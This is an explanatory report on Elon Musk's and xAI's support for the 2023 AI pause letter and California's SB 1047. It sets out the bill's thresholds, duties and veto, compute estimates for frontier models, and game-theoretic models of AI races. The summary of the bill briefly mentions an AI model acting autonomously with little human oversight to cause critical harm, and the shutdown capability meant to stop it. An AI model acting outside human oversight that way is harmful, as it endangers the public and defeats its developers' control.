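# Elon Musk and xAI's support for an AI pause and for California's SB 1047

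## Who Musk and xAI are, and what each of them said

Elon Musk is the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and the founder of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. He has backed two well-known attempts to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their largest systems for six months. In August 2024 he endorsed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a California bill that would have required safety measures from companies building the most expensive AI models. The state legislature passed the bill that week, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

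Musk had his own AI company both when he backed the pause letter and when he backed SB 1047. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter came out. By August 2024 xAI was competing with OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of which opposed the bill (CalMatters, 2024). Musk was therefore asking for limits on an industry he had recently entered, and his reasons are disputed.

### Frontier developers and the race between them

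A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Legislators need something they can measure, and they have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. SB 1047 added a minimum training cost, and a model that met both thresholds was a "covered model" under the bill. Compute is only a rough measure of capability, because a developer with better methods can train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

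Some laws' requirements also depend on the size of the company. SB 53, a later California bill on frontier models, places heavier duties on "large frontier developers". According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold for this category from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' objections. A company can therefore meet the technical definition of a frontier developer but have too little revenue to face the heavier duties.

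The leader is the developer with the most capable models, and trailing developers are those whose models are measurably behind. These positions can change within months, which is a large part of why people describe the business as a race. Customers can switch quickly to a better model, and investors and engineers tend to follow. A developer that spends three extra months on safety tests gives its rivals that time to catch up or pull ahead, unless they do the same. Worry about the technology does not remove this pressure, and may add to it if a developer trusts itself with a powerful system more than it trusts its rivals.

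Musk has warned about this competitive pressure and has also urged xAI to move quickly. In 2017 he wrote that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon,’* (Pastis, 2023) cites that remark alongside the launch of xAI. In February 2026 Musk told xAI's staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" and that whoever moves faster will lead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

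"Restraint" here means any rule or agreement that slows, stops or sets conditions on the development of AI models. Its form matters a good deal to a company that is behind. A freeze stops every developer at its current level, which preserves the gaps between them, while a cap lets developers below a stated level continue until they reach it. In 2026, people also began using the word "pacing" for deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it.

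### xAI from 2023 to 2026

Before he founded xAI in 2023, Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google later bought. He also co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and sat on its first board until he left in 2018. xAI was the first AI laboratory he ran by himself.

X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), an extract from Nevada's business register. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported from the filing that Musk was the sole director and Jared Birchall, who also ran Musk's family office, was the secretary. News outlets first reported the incorporation in April, when Businessworld noted that it had come before Musk's support for the pause letter.

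Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, with the stated aim to "understand the true nature of the universe". The company had hired several of its staff from DeepMind and Microsoft. It listed Dan Hendrycks as an adviser; he directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. By the summer of 2024, xAI had opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee.

In March 2025 Musk merged xAI with X, formerly Twitter, under a holding company called XAI Holdings. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described the holding company as carrying billions of dollars in debt and earning little, with much of its income coming from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX then bought XAI Holdings. Musk signed the announcement of 2 February 2026, and people familiar with the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion,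 according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Condon and O'Brien (2026) reported that the merger came before a possible stock market listing. SpaceX shares began trading in June, so the AI business now has outside shareholders as well as Musk.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, counted nine departures since 2024 among the eleven people who co-founded xAI with Musk. Musk wrote the same month that he was rebuilding the company "from the foundations up". He is the one constant since the Nevada filing, which matters when asking whether "xAI" ever held a view of its own.

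Below, "xAI" means Musk's AI business under all of its names, since that was its name when he made both of his best-known endorsements. In May 2026 Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company under SpaceX and would become SpaceXAI. The change became official on 6 July, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported. Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* dates the new name to February, when SpaceX bought xAI, but the company's own post on X is from July. On 4 October 2026 Musk announced that the name would change again, to SpaceXSI. President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that US documents would say "super" intelligence instead of "artificial", and Khaleej Times' *Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI after Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ push* (2026) linked the renaming to that speech. According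 to Cybernews, the company's X account soon took the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, and its website and privacy policy followed.

### Musk's word and the company's position

Musk's posts and signatures are his own. A company takes a position by writing to the legislature or the governor, registering for or against a bill, sending someone to testify, paying lobbyists, or going to court. Lawyers review these actions, which stay on file and can be held against the company later. A post on X has almost no downside for its author, unless it supports a rule that would burden the author's own business.

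That last condition affects how much a statement reveals. Economists call an act a costly signal when it is burdensome enough that someone without the professed motive wouldn't do it. Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 might qualify, because Hetzner (2024) noted at the time, in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, that the bill would likely affect him through xAI. Whether the burden would have been heavy enough depends on what the bill required and of whom.

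There is no known record of xAI taking a formal position on the pause letter. This is unsurprising, because the company was then two weeks old and unannounced, and Musk was its only director.

By August 2024, xAI was a working company that could easily have written to the legislature about SB 1047. Musk endorsed the bill in a post on X on 26 August, in the last week in which the legislature could act. He called the decision "a tough call" and hedged his support, writing, "I think California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill." He wrote in the first person and mentioned his twenty years of advocating AI regulation, but did not mention xAI.

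xAI is not among the registered supporters or opponents of SB 1047 listed in a California Assembly committee analysis of 18 June 2024. This is weak evidence of its position, because OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed either, though all three came out against the bill. Large companies often leave registration to trade associations, and several of these, including TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, registered in opposition. The analysis also predates Musk's post by more than two months.

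The closest xAI came to a company position on the bill was its head of legal, Rob Keele, signing a statement in support. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that employees of leading AI companies published the statement in September 2024. Keele's signature did not commit xAI, but it is hard to imagine the company's senior lawyer signing if Musk had objected, so it is decent evidence that nobody at the top of xAI was working against the bill. xAI also had a looser tie to the bill through Hendrycks, the adviser named on its website. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the organisation he directs, co-sponsored the bill, though this does not establish a company position either.

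Press coverage does not establish xAI's position either, and it can mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed the bill's supporters as the Center for AI Safety, Musk, the newspaper's own editorial board and Anthropic. It listed Musk as an individual and head of Tesla, without mentioning xAI. It counted Anthropic as a supporter, although Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic's letter to Newsom declined to support or oppose the final bill explicitly. If reporters could overstate the support of a company that had put its view in writing, there is reason to doubt a claim that "xAI supported SB 1047" when the only document behind it is a post by the company's owner. It is safe to say that Musk and xAI's head of legal supported the bill, and that no formal position by xAI is on record.

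Musk and xAI are not entirely separate, because Musk runs the company and is at least willing to have it file the lawsuits it files. His posts are evidence of what he thought, or wanted people to believe he thought, while the company's acts help show which rules he was prepared to accept for his own business. xAI has brought two suits against state AI laws, in December 2025 and April 2026.

Musk's most recent and shortest statement of support was a post that read "Dario is right". It did not commit SpaceX to anything. He was referring to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who called for pacing AI development in September 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took a similar position. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI to be ‘SpaceXSI’* describes both men as calling for a deliberate slowdown at the frontier.

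| Date | Event | Who acted | xAI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Signs the open letter asking for a six-month pause | Musk | Two weeks old, not yet announced |
| 26 August 2024 | Posts on X that California "should probably pass" SB 1047 | Musk | Separate company with a new cluster in Memphis |
| December 2025 | Sues over a state AI law | xAI | Merged with X |
| April 2026 | Brings a second suit over a state AI law | xAI | Owned by SpaceX |
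| September 2026 | Posts "Dario is right" | Musk | Part of a listed SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI |

Every expression of support in the table comes from Musk, and every act by the company opposes a rule. This pattern is suggestive, but the laws that xAI challenged were not SB 1047, and a person can consistently favour one law and dislike another. One event belongs partly to both groups. At the end of September 2026, Musk joined other technology executives at the White House for the signing of a voluntary pledge on AI safety. Jalopnik's *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026) stressed that the pledge has no legal force.

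### The puzzle

Musk twice supported limits on AI development while xAI was behind its competitors. In March 2023, when xAI had no model, he called on all developers to pause. In August 2024, he endorsed SB 1047 while three of xAI's larger competitors were fighting it, although he could have stayed silent and left the opposition to them. Both decisions go against a common argument that a trailing developer should resist such limits, because a freeze would keep it behind its rivals and even milder rules would take up staff and money it needs to catch up.

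There are three main explanations for Musk's support, and more than one may be true. He may have meant what he said, since he had been warning about the dangers of AI since at least 2014, long before he had an AI company to protect. He may have wanted to slow his rivals by backing rules that would burden them more than his own company, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Or he may have been continuing his quarrel with OpenAI, which he helped found, left in 2018, and had sued twice by the time he endorsed the bill.

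## What the pause letter and SB 1047 asked for, and whom they would have bound

How much Musk stood to lose by supporting the pause letter and SB 1047 depends on what they would have required of xAI. The letter would have restricted almost nothing that xAI was capable of doing in 2023. SB 1047 would have applied to xAI from early 2025, and published estimates suggest that xAI would have been the first company with a model large enough to be covered.

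### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023. Fortune (2023) described the institute as one of the most vocal groups calling for more regulation of AI. The letter's central request was for "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, had come out that month.

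The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include "all key actors", and to last at least six months. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories set no end date and did not explain what should happen if six months passed without agreement on the protocols.

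The letter did not define "more powerful". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to models "larger" than GPT-4. That is a different test, because size refers to a model's parameters or training compute rather than what it can do. OpenAI had published neither figure for GPT-4, so a rival could not have known in advance whether its next model would exceed the threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, an estimate it labels low-precision.

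The line was vague, but it was plainly a cap rather than a freeze. OpenAI had already reached it and would have had to stop training anything better. Google would have reached it soon, since Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced that December, took 5.0 × 10^25 operations to train. Developers further behind could have continued. In its answers, the institute described a "very small pool" of actors and ruled out any ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market. OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of training compute, and the signatories replied, "That point is now."

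xAI was two weeks old and had no model at all. Under the pause it could have hired researchers, bought chips and trained a model up to GPT-4's level. A six-month pause starting on 22 March would have ended in late September 2023, about ten weeks after Musk announced the company. The first xAI model in Epoch's list of those above 10^25 operations is Grok-2, from 2024, at an estimated 3.0 × 10^25. That is some 40% more than the estimate for GPT-4, and Epoch's database, *Compute-intensive models*, notes xAI's own statement that Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4. The pause would therefore have had to last into 2024 before it stopped anything xAI actually did.

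Besides the pause, the letter Musk signed called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, audits and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI. Any of these could have applied to xAI later, especially once it had a large computing cluster. But the letter left the details to governments and set no dates or thresholds, and signing it required little of him.

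Neither OpenAI, Microsoft nor Google had commented by the time Fortune reported on the letter on 29 March.

### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 was more exact. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have let anyone train a model of any size, but developers would have had to meet conditions if they trained one above certain thresholds.

Until the end of 2026, SB 1047 would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate the cost at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a company that owned its chips could not have avoided coverage by reporting only its electricity costs. The compute threshold was nearly five times Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

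The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Epoch estimates that xAI used about that much computation to train the whole of Grok-2. Below that threshold, the fine-tuned copy remained a "derivative" of the original model, and the original developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not pose unreasonable risks. This worried developers who release their models for anyone to download, because they cannot control what others do with the copies.

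From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. As computing got cheaper, the cost of a training run of a given size could therefore have fallen below $100 million, and the bill would no longer have covered it, whatever compute threshold the agency set.

The duties all related to "critical harm". The bill defined this as:

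- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed.

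Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The developer would also have needed to be capable of a "full shutdown", meaning it could stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. The definition did not cover copies that other people had already downloaded.

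The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm, when it would shut the model down, and how it could change the protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to publish a version with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and give the state attorney general the full version on request. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) that most of its safeguards amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. This describes the protocol fairly but understates the bill's rules on releasing models.

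Before releasing a covered model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model, whatever the commercial cost, or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

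Within 30 days of releasing a model, and every year after that, the developer would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a model acting autonomously without a user's request. From 1 January 2026, it would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. SB 53, the law California passed a year later, does not require these audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

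SB 1047 would have given employees the right to take concerns to the attorney general or the state labour commissioner, and barred developers from retaliating against them or using employment contracts to silence them. The protection would have extended to contractors and to unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. It would also have covered warnings about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill, provided the employee had reasonable cause to think the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

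The attorney general would have enforced all this in the civil courts. From 2026, fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and court orders. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, which would have put developers with weaker precautions than their competitors at a disadvantage.

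SB 1047 also had a shorter set of rules for companies that operate large computing clusters. They would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' use of it. These rules would have affected xAI only if it rented capacity to others.

### What the August amendments removed

Musk endorsed a milder bill than the one the industry had opposed for most of the year. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, described the July version, which required developers to certify their compliance to a new division of the Government Operations Agency "under penalty of perjury". In her article, one start-up founder objected that a small unelected body would be writing vague safety standards "on a whim".

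In August, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, removed the new oversight body and the criminal penalties for perjury, Quartz reported. A signed statement of compliance replaced the sworn certification. The final text still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. Board members could not have a financial interest in the companies concerned, although one seat went to someone from the AI industry.

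Much of this came from Anthropic, which had sent Wiener a list of recommendations. The final text allowed fines for harm to the public or an imminent threat to public safety, and it did not make court orders depend on actual harm. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) therefore slightly overstates the protection for companies when it says the amendments made clear that a company would not be punished unless its model harmed the public. Still, a developer would have been unlikely to be fined for poor paperwork alone.

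As far as the record shows, Musk had not publicly backed the earlier version. His endorsement is therefore evidence only that he would accept the amended one, which had no criminal penalties for executives who signed a false statement.

### Would the bill have covered xAI?

No known model was large enough to be covered by SB 1047 when Musk endorsed the bill. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), updated that October, found no model trained with more than 10^26 operations and projected that the top models would pass that mark in 2024 or 2025. Epoch's later estimates for models from xAI and some of its rivals are as follows.

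| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (operations) | Epoch's confidence in the estimate | Share of SB 1047's compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision | 21% |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | High precision | 30% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision | 38% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low precision | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision | 64% |
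| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 150% |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision | 460% |

Grok-2 fell well below the bill's compute threshold, but Grok-3, which xAI released on 17 February 2025, used about fifteen times as much compute and would have been covered. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3 as the first model in its data above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch could not estimate the compute for some rival models, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, so another company may have crossed the threshold earlier. The figures for xAI also rest partly on what the company chose to disclose, and in its work on the later Grok 4, Epoch warned that xAI's public statements are "often vague". Even if the estimate for Grok-3 were four times too high, the model would still have exceeded the threshold.

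Grok-3 would have met both of the bill's conditions, since a rough calculation puts its training cost above $100 million. Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 operations assumes that xAI trained the model on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the run would have taken about 128 million chip-hours at full speed. The cost exceeds $100 million at any price above 78 cents per chip-hour, and cloud providers typically charged two dollars or more in 2024, which gives at least $256 million. The true figure was probably much higher, because real training runs are much less efficient than the theoretical maximum.

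The bill's text has no general start date, so under California's usual rule it would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. Grok-3 came out nearly seven weeks later. Training it on 100,000 chips would have taken about 53 days even at full theoretical speed, so training almost certainly began in 2024. xAI could have argued that the duties a developer had to meet "before beginning to initially train" a model did not apply to a run already under way. The rules on release would still have applied. xAI would have had to test the model for critical harm before releasing it, and file a signed statement of compliance by 19 March 2025. Audits and fines would have followed in 2026.

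Musk almost certainly expected xAI to train models above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. When he endorsed the bill, he had just opened the Memphis cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could perform that many operations in under twelve days at full theoretical speed, or in perhaps a month at realistic efficiency.

The size of the burden is harder to judge. Based on the minimum cost above, the maximum fine would have been about $26 million for a first violation involving Grok-3 and about $77 million for a later one. Both are small next to xAI's $250 billion valuation in the SpaceX deal. An order blocking a release would have harmed xAI far more, and damages after a catastrophe might have too. Routine compliance would have involved staff, testing, audits and some delay. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic would have faced the same work once they trained models of the same size, but xAI had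 fewer people to do it and, according to the published estimates, would have had to do it first.

On the face of the text, a company could not have escaped SB 1047 by moving out of California. The bill defined a "developer" as any person or nongovernmental organisation that trained a covered model, wherever its headquarters or computers were. It would therefore have applied to xAI, a Nevada corporation with a cluster in Tennessee. When opponents warned that companies would leave the state, Wiener argued that the bill covered any developer doing business in California. A company might have challenged the state's power to regulate training that took place elsewhere, and a court might have narrowed the bill. To avoid the rules without a lawsuit, xAI would probably have had to give up its Californian customers, an unattractive option for a company whose chatbot was built into a social network.

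### Who took which side

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, after his amendments and five days before Musk's post. It wrote that it supported developing frontier models safely but wanted federal rules instead of state ones. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill" in its letter, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. OpenAI's main objection was that the state would regulate instead of the federal government. A company can hold that view and still accept every safety measure in the bill, but it can also use that view to avoid regulation, because Congress had passed nothing comparable and showed little sign of doing so.

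Google and Meta's formal positions on SB 1047 were more measured than the headlines suggested. Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended", and Meta registered "Concerns". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) nonetheless listed both companies, along with OpenAI, among the opponents who feared that the bill might hamper innovation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much blunter. In a post praising computer scientist Andrew Ng's attack on the bill, he wrote that it would "essentially kill open source AI".

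Anthropic became more favourable to the bill as its text changed. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that legislation of this kind was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. By late August the company had written to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this. It also said it could feasibly comply, according to *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (Ghaffary, 2024). This is some of the best evidence of how demanding the final bill was, because Anthropic expected to train covered models and had studied the text in detail.

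Start-ups, investors and open-source developers had a different worry from the large companies. They told Goldman that the rules could concentrate AI in the hands of a few rich companies that could afford to comply. This does not fit very well with the positions of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would presumably have been more supportive of SB 1047 if it had favored the largest developers. Wiener also pointed out that the cost thresholds would exempt most smaller start-ups.

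Musk announced his support for SB 1047 on Monday 26 August, two days before the Assembly voted. He described the decision as a "tough call" and expected it to "make some people upset". The one reason he gave in the full post, which Quartz printed, was that AI should be regulated like any other technology that could endanger the public.

The post firmly supports AI regulation in general but is lukewarm about SB 1047. Its only argument would support almost any AI safety law, and Musk did not mention any of the bill's provisions, such as the shutdown capability or the audits. He also did not explain why the decision was tough. He may have been thinking of the cost to xAI, friends in the industry who hated the bill, or his general dislike of Californian regulation. The hedging makes the post look less like a calculated campaign, since someone determined to burden his rivals would have had reason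 to be more emphatic. He could also easily have done more. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, all critics of the bill, had registered lobbyists working on it.

Ghaffary described Musk's support for SB 1047 as unexpected. It put him on the same side as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and against several prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna.

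### The vote and the veto

The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. On 28 August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Early reports, before the final count, gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9. The bill had lost some Senate support over the summer, even though Wiener had weakened it. With margins this wide, Musk's post is unlikely to have decided the result. It may have been more useful over the following month, while the governor was deciding whether to sign the bill.

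Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

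These objections imply opposite changes to the bill. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the bill was too narrow, and fixing it would have meant covering many more companies, but if a large model doing harmless work needs no special rules, the bill was too broad. A supporter could reply that nobody knows before release what people will do with a general-purpose model, so tests have to look at what it can do, and that training compute is an easy way to make a first guess at which models need testing.

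Newsom also wanted rules that could adapt to the technology and rested on "empirical evidence and science". The bill already allowed for some adaptation by having its compute thresholds revised yearly, though the revisions would not have begun until 2027 and the dollar thresholds would have stayed. He also noted in the message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he did not want to hold back innovation unnecessarily.

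Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He vetoed the bill and announced work on new guardrails with a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener responded that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". xAI released Grok-3 less than five months after the veto.

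## What race theory predicts for a developer that is behind

Formal models of technology races point to two opposite predictions about a trailing developer such as xAI. It should either resist restraint, because it would lose its chance to catch up, or welcome restraint, because it could catch up while the leaders are held back. Both predictions can be correct because they concern different rules. Much depends on whether the rule is a freeze or a cap, and on whether it also applies to the developer's rivals.

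### Why a trailing developer might resist

The simplest argument is that the leader would have the best model on the market for as long as a freeze lasted. It could use that time to sign up customers while the trailing developer was stuck selling a worse model.

Milder rules can also hurt a trailing developer. Much of the work of complying with a safety law, such as writing a protocol or hiring an auditor, costs about the same for a small company as for a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's budget.

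A trailing developer may also have more to gain from taking risks, which a safety rule would limit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the trade-off between safety and speed, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

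A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. When every team's capability is public, the equilibrium depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so its payoff from winning is at most about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to compete if s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

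With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%, and if it is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution. The most capable team always wins. The second team affects the outcome only by pushing the leader to take more risk to stay ahead as the gap narrows.

In the version of the model where each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and full enmity this is x/2, so a team with a capability of 0.5 has a safety level of 0.25 and a team with a capability of 1.5 has a safety level of 0.75. A strong team is likely to win anyway, so it has more to lose by making its own AI dangerous. This version comes closest to the popular idea that a developer that is behind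 will be reckless.

Later work suggests that only some laggards are reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states competing to deploy a risky technology. If the laggard is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, it does not use the technology before catching up. A highly hostile laggard that is close behind cuts corners. If these results apply to companies, xAI was probably harmless in March 2023, when it had no AI model. By August 2024 it had a large computing cluster and its owner had sued OpenAI twice, so it looked more like a laggard that would cut corners.

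Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take risks, but it is weaker than the study's title implies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game in which a "Safe" choice moved a player forward one step and an "Unsafe" choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The data did not support either of the preregistered hypotheses that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

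In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. This result was barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After rounds in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed. The opponent's previous choice predicted a player's choice much more reliably than position in the race did.

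### Pausing alone and pausing together

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled the choice between racing and pausing for two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that could develop superintelligence. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both, and a state that wins after pausing has no chance of causing one. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

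Their formulas show why a laggard is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose that the winner takes everything, that there is little uncertainty about the technology, and that the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning if both states pause. Racing while the other pauses raises the frontrunner's chance to 92% and the laggard's from 27% to 62%. Because the laggard gains more from racing, it will pause, even if the frontrunner does, only if it thinks catastrophe is at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. The frontrunner's threshold is about 0.4.

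This prediction is about voluntary restraint, whereas a law would also bind the rival. If both states consider a catastrophe exactly as bad as a safe win is good, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.44 if it races alone, 0.27 if both pause and 0.08 if both race. It would prefer to race alone, but the frontrunner would respond by racing too, so the laggard's realistic choice is between a mutual race and an enforced pause. The pause is better for the laggard however mild the catastrophe, because it has a 27% chance of winning either way and only the race risks catastrophe.

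The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a similar result. If a regulator could make every team take full precautions, the most capable team would still win, but the second team would no longer face a disaster. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the second team's payoff would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. The requirement would make no difference to the second team at full enmity, because a rival's safe success would be worth nothing to it, or at an enmity of 0.3 or less, because the leader would take every precaution anyway. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model so that a team's expected payoff is proportional to expected safety, which gives a team that does not yet know its rank a reason to want everyone to be careful.

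A leader might also offer a laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. Neither the pause letter nor SB 1047 offered xAI a share of its rivals' discoveries.

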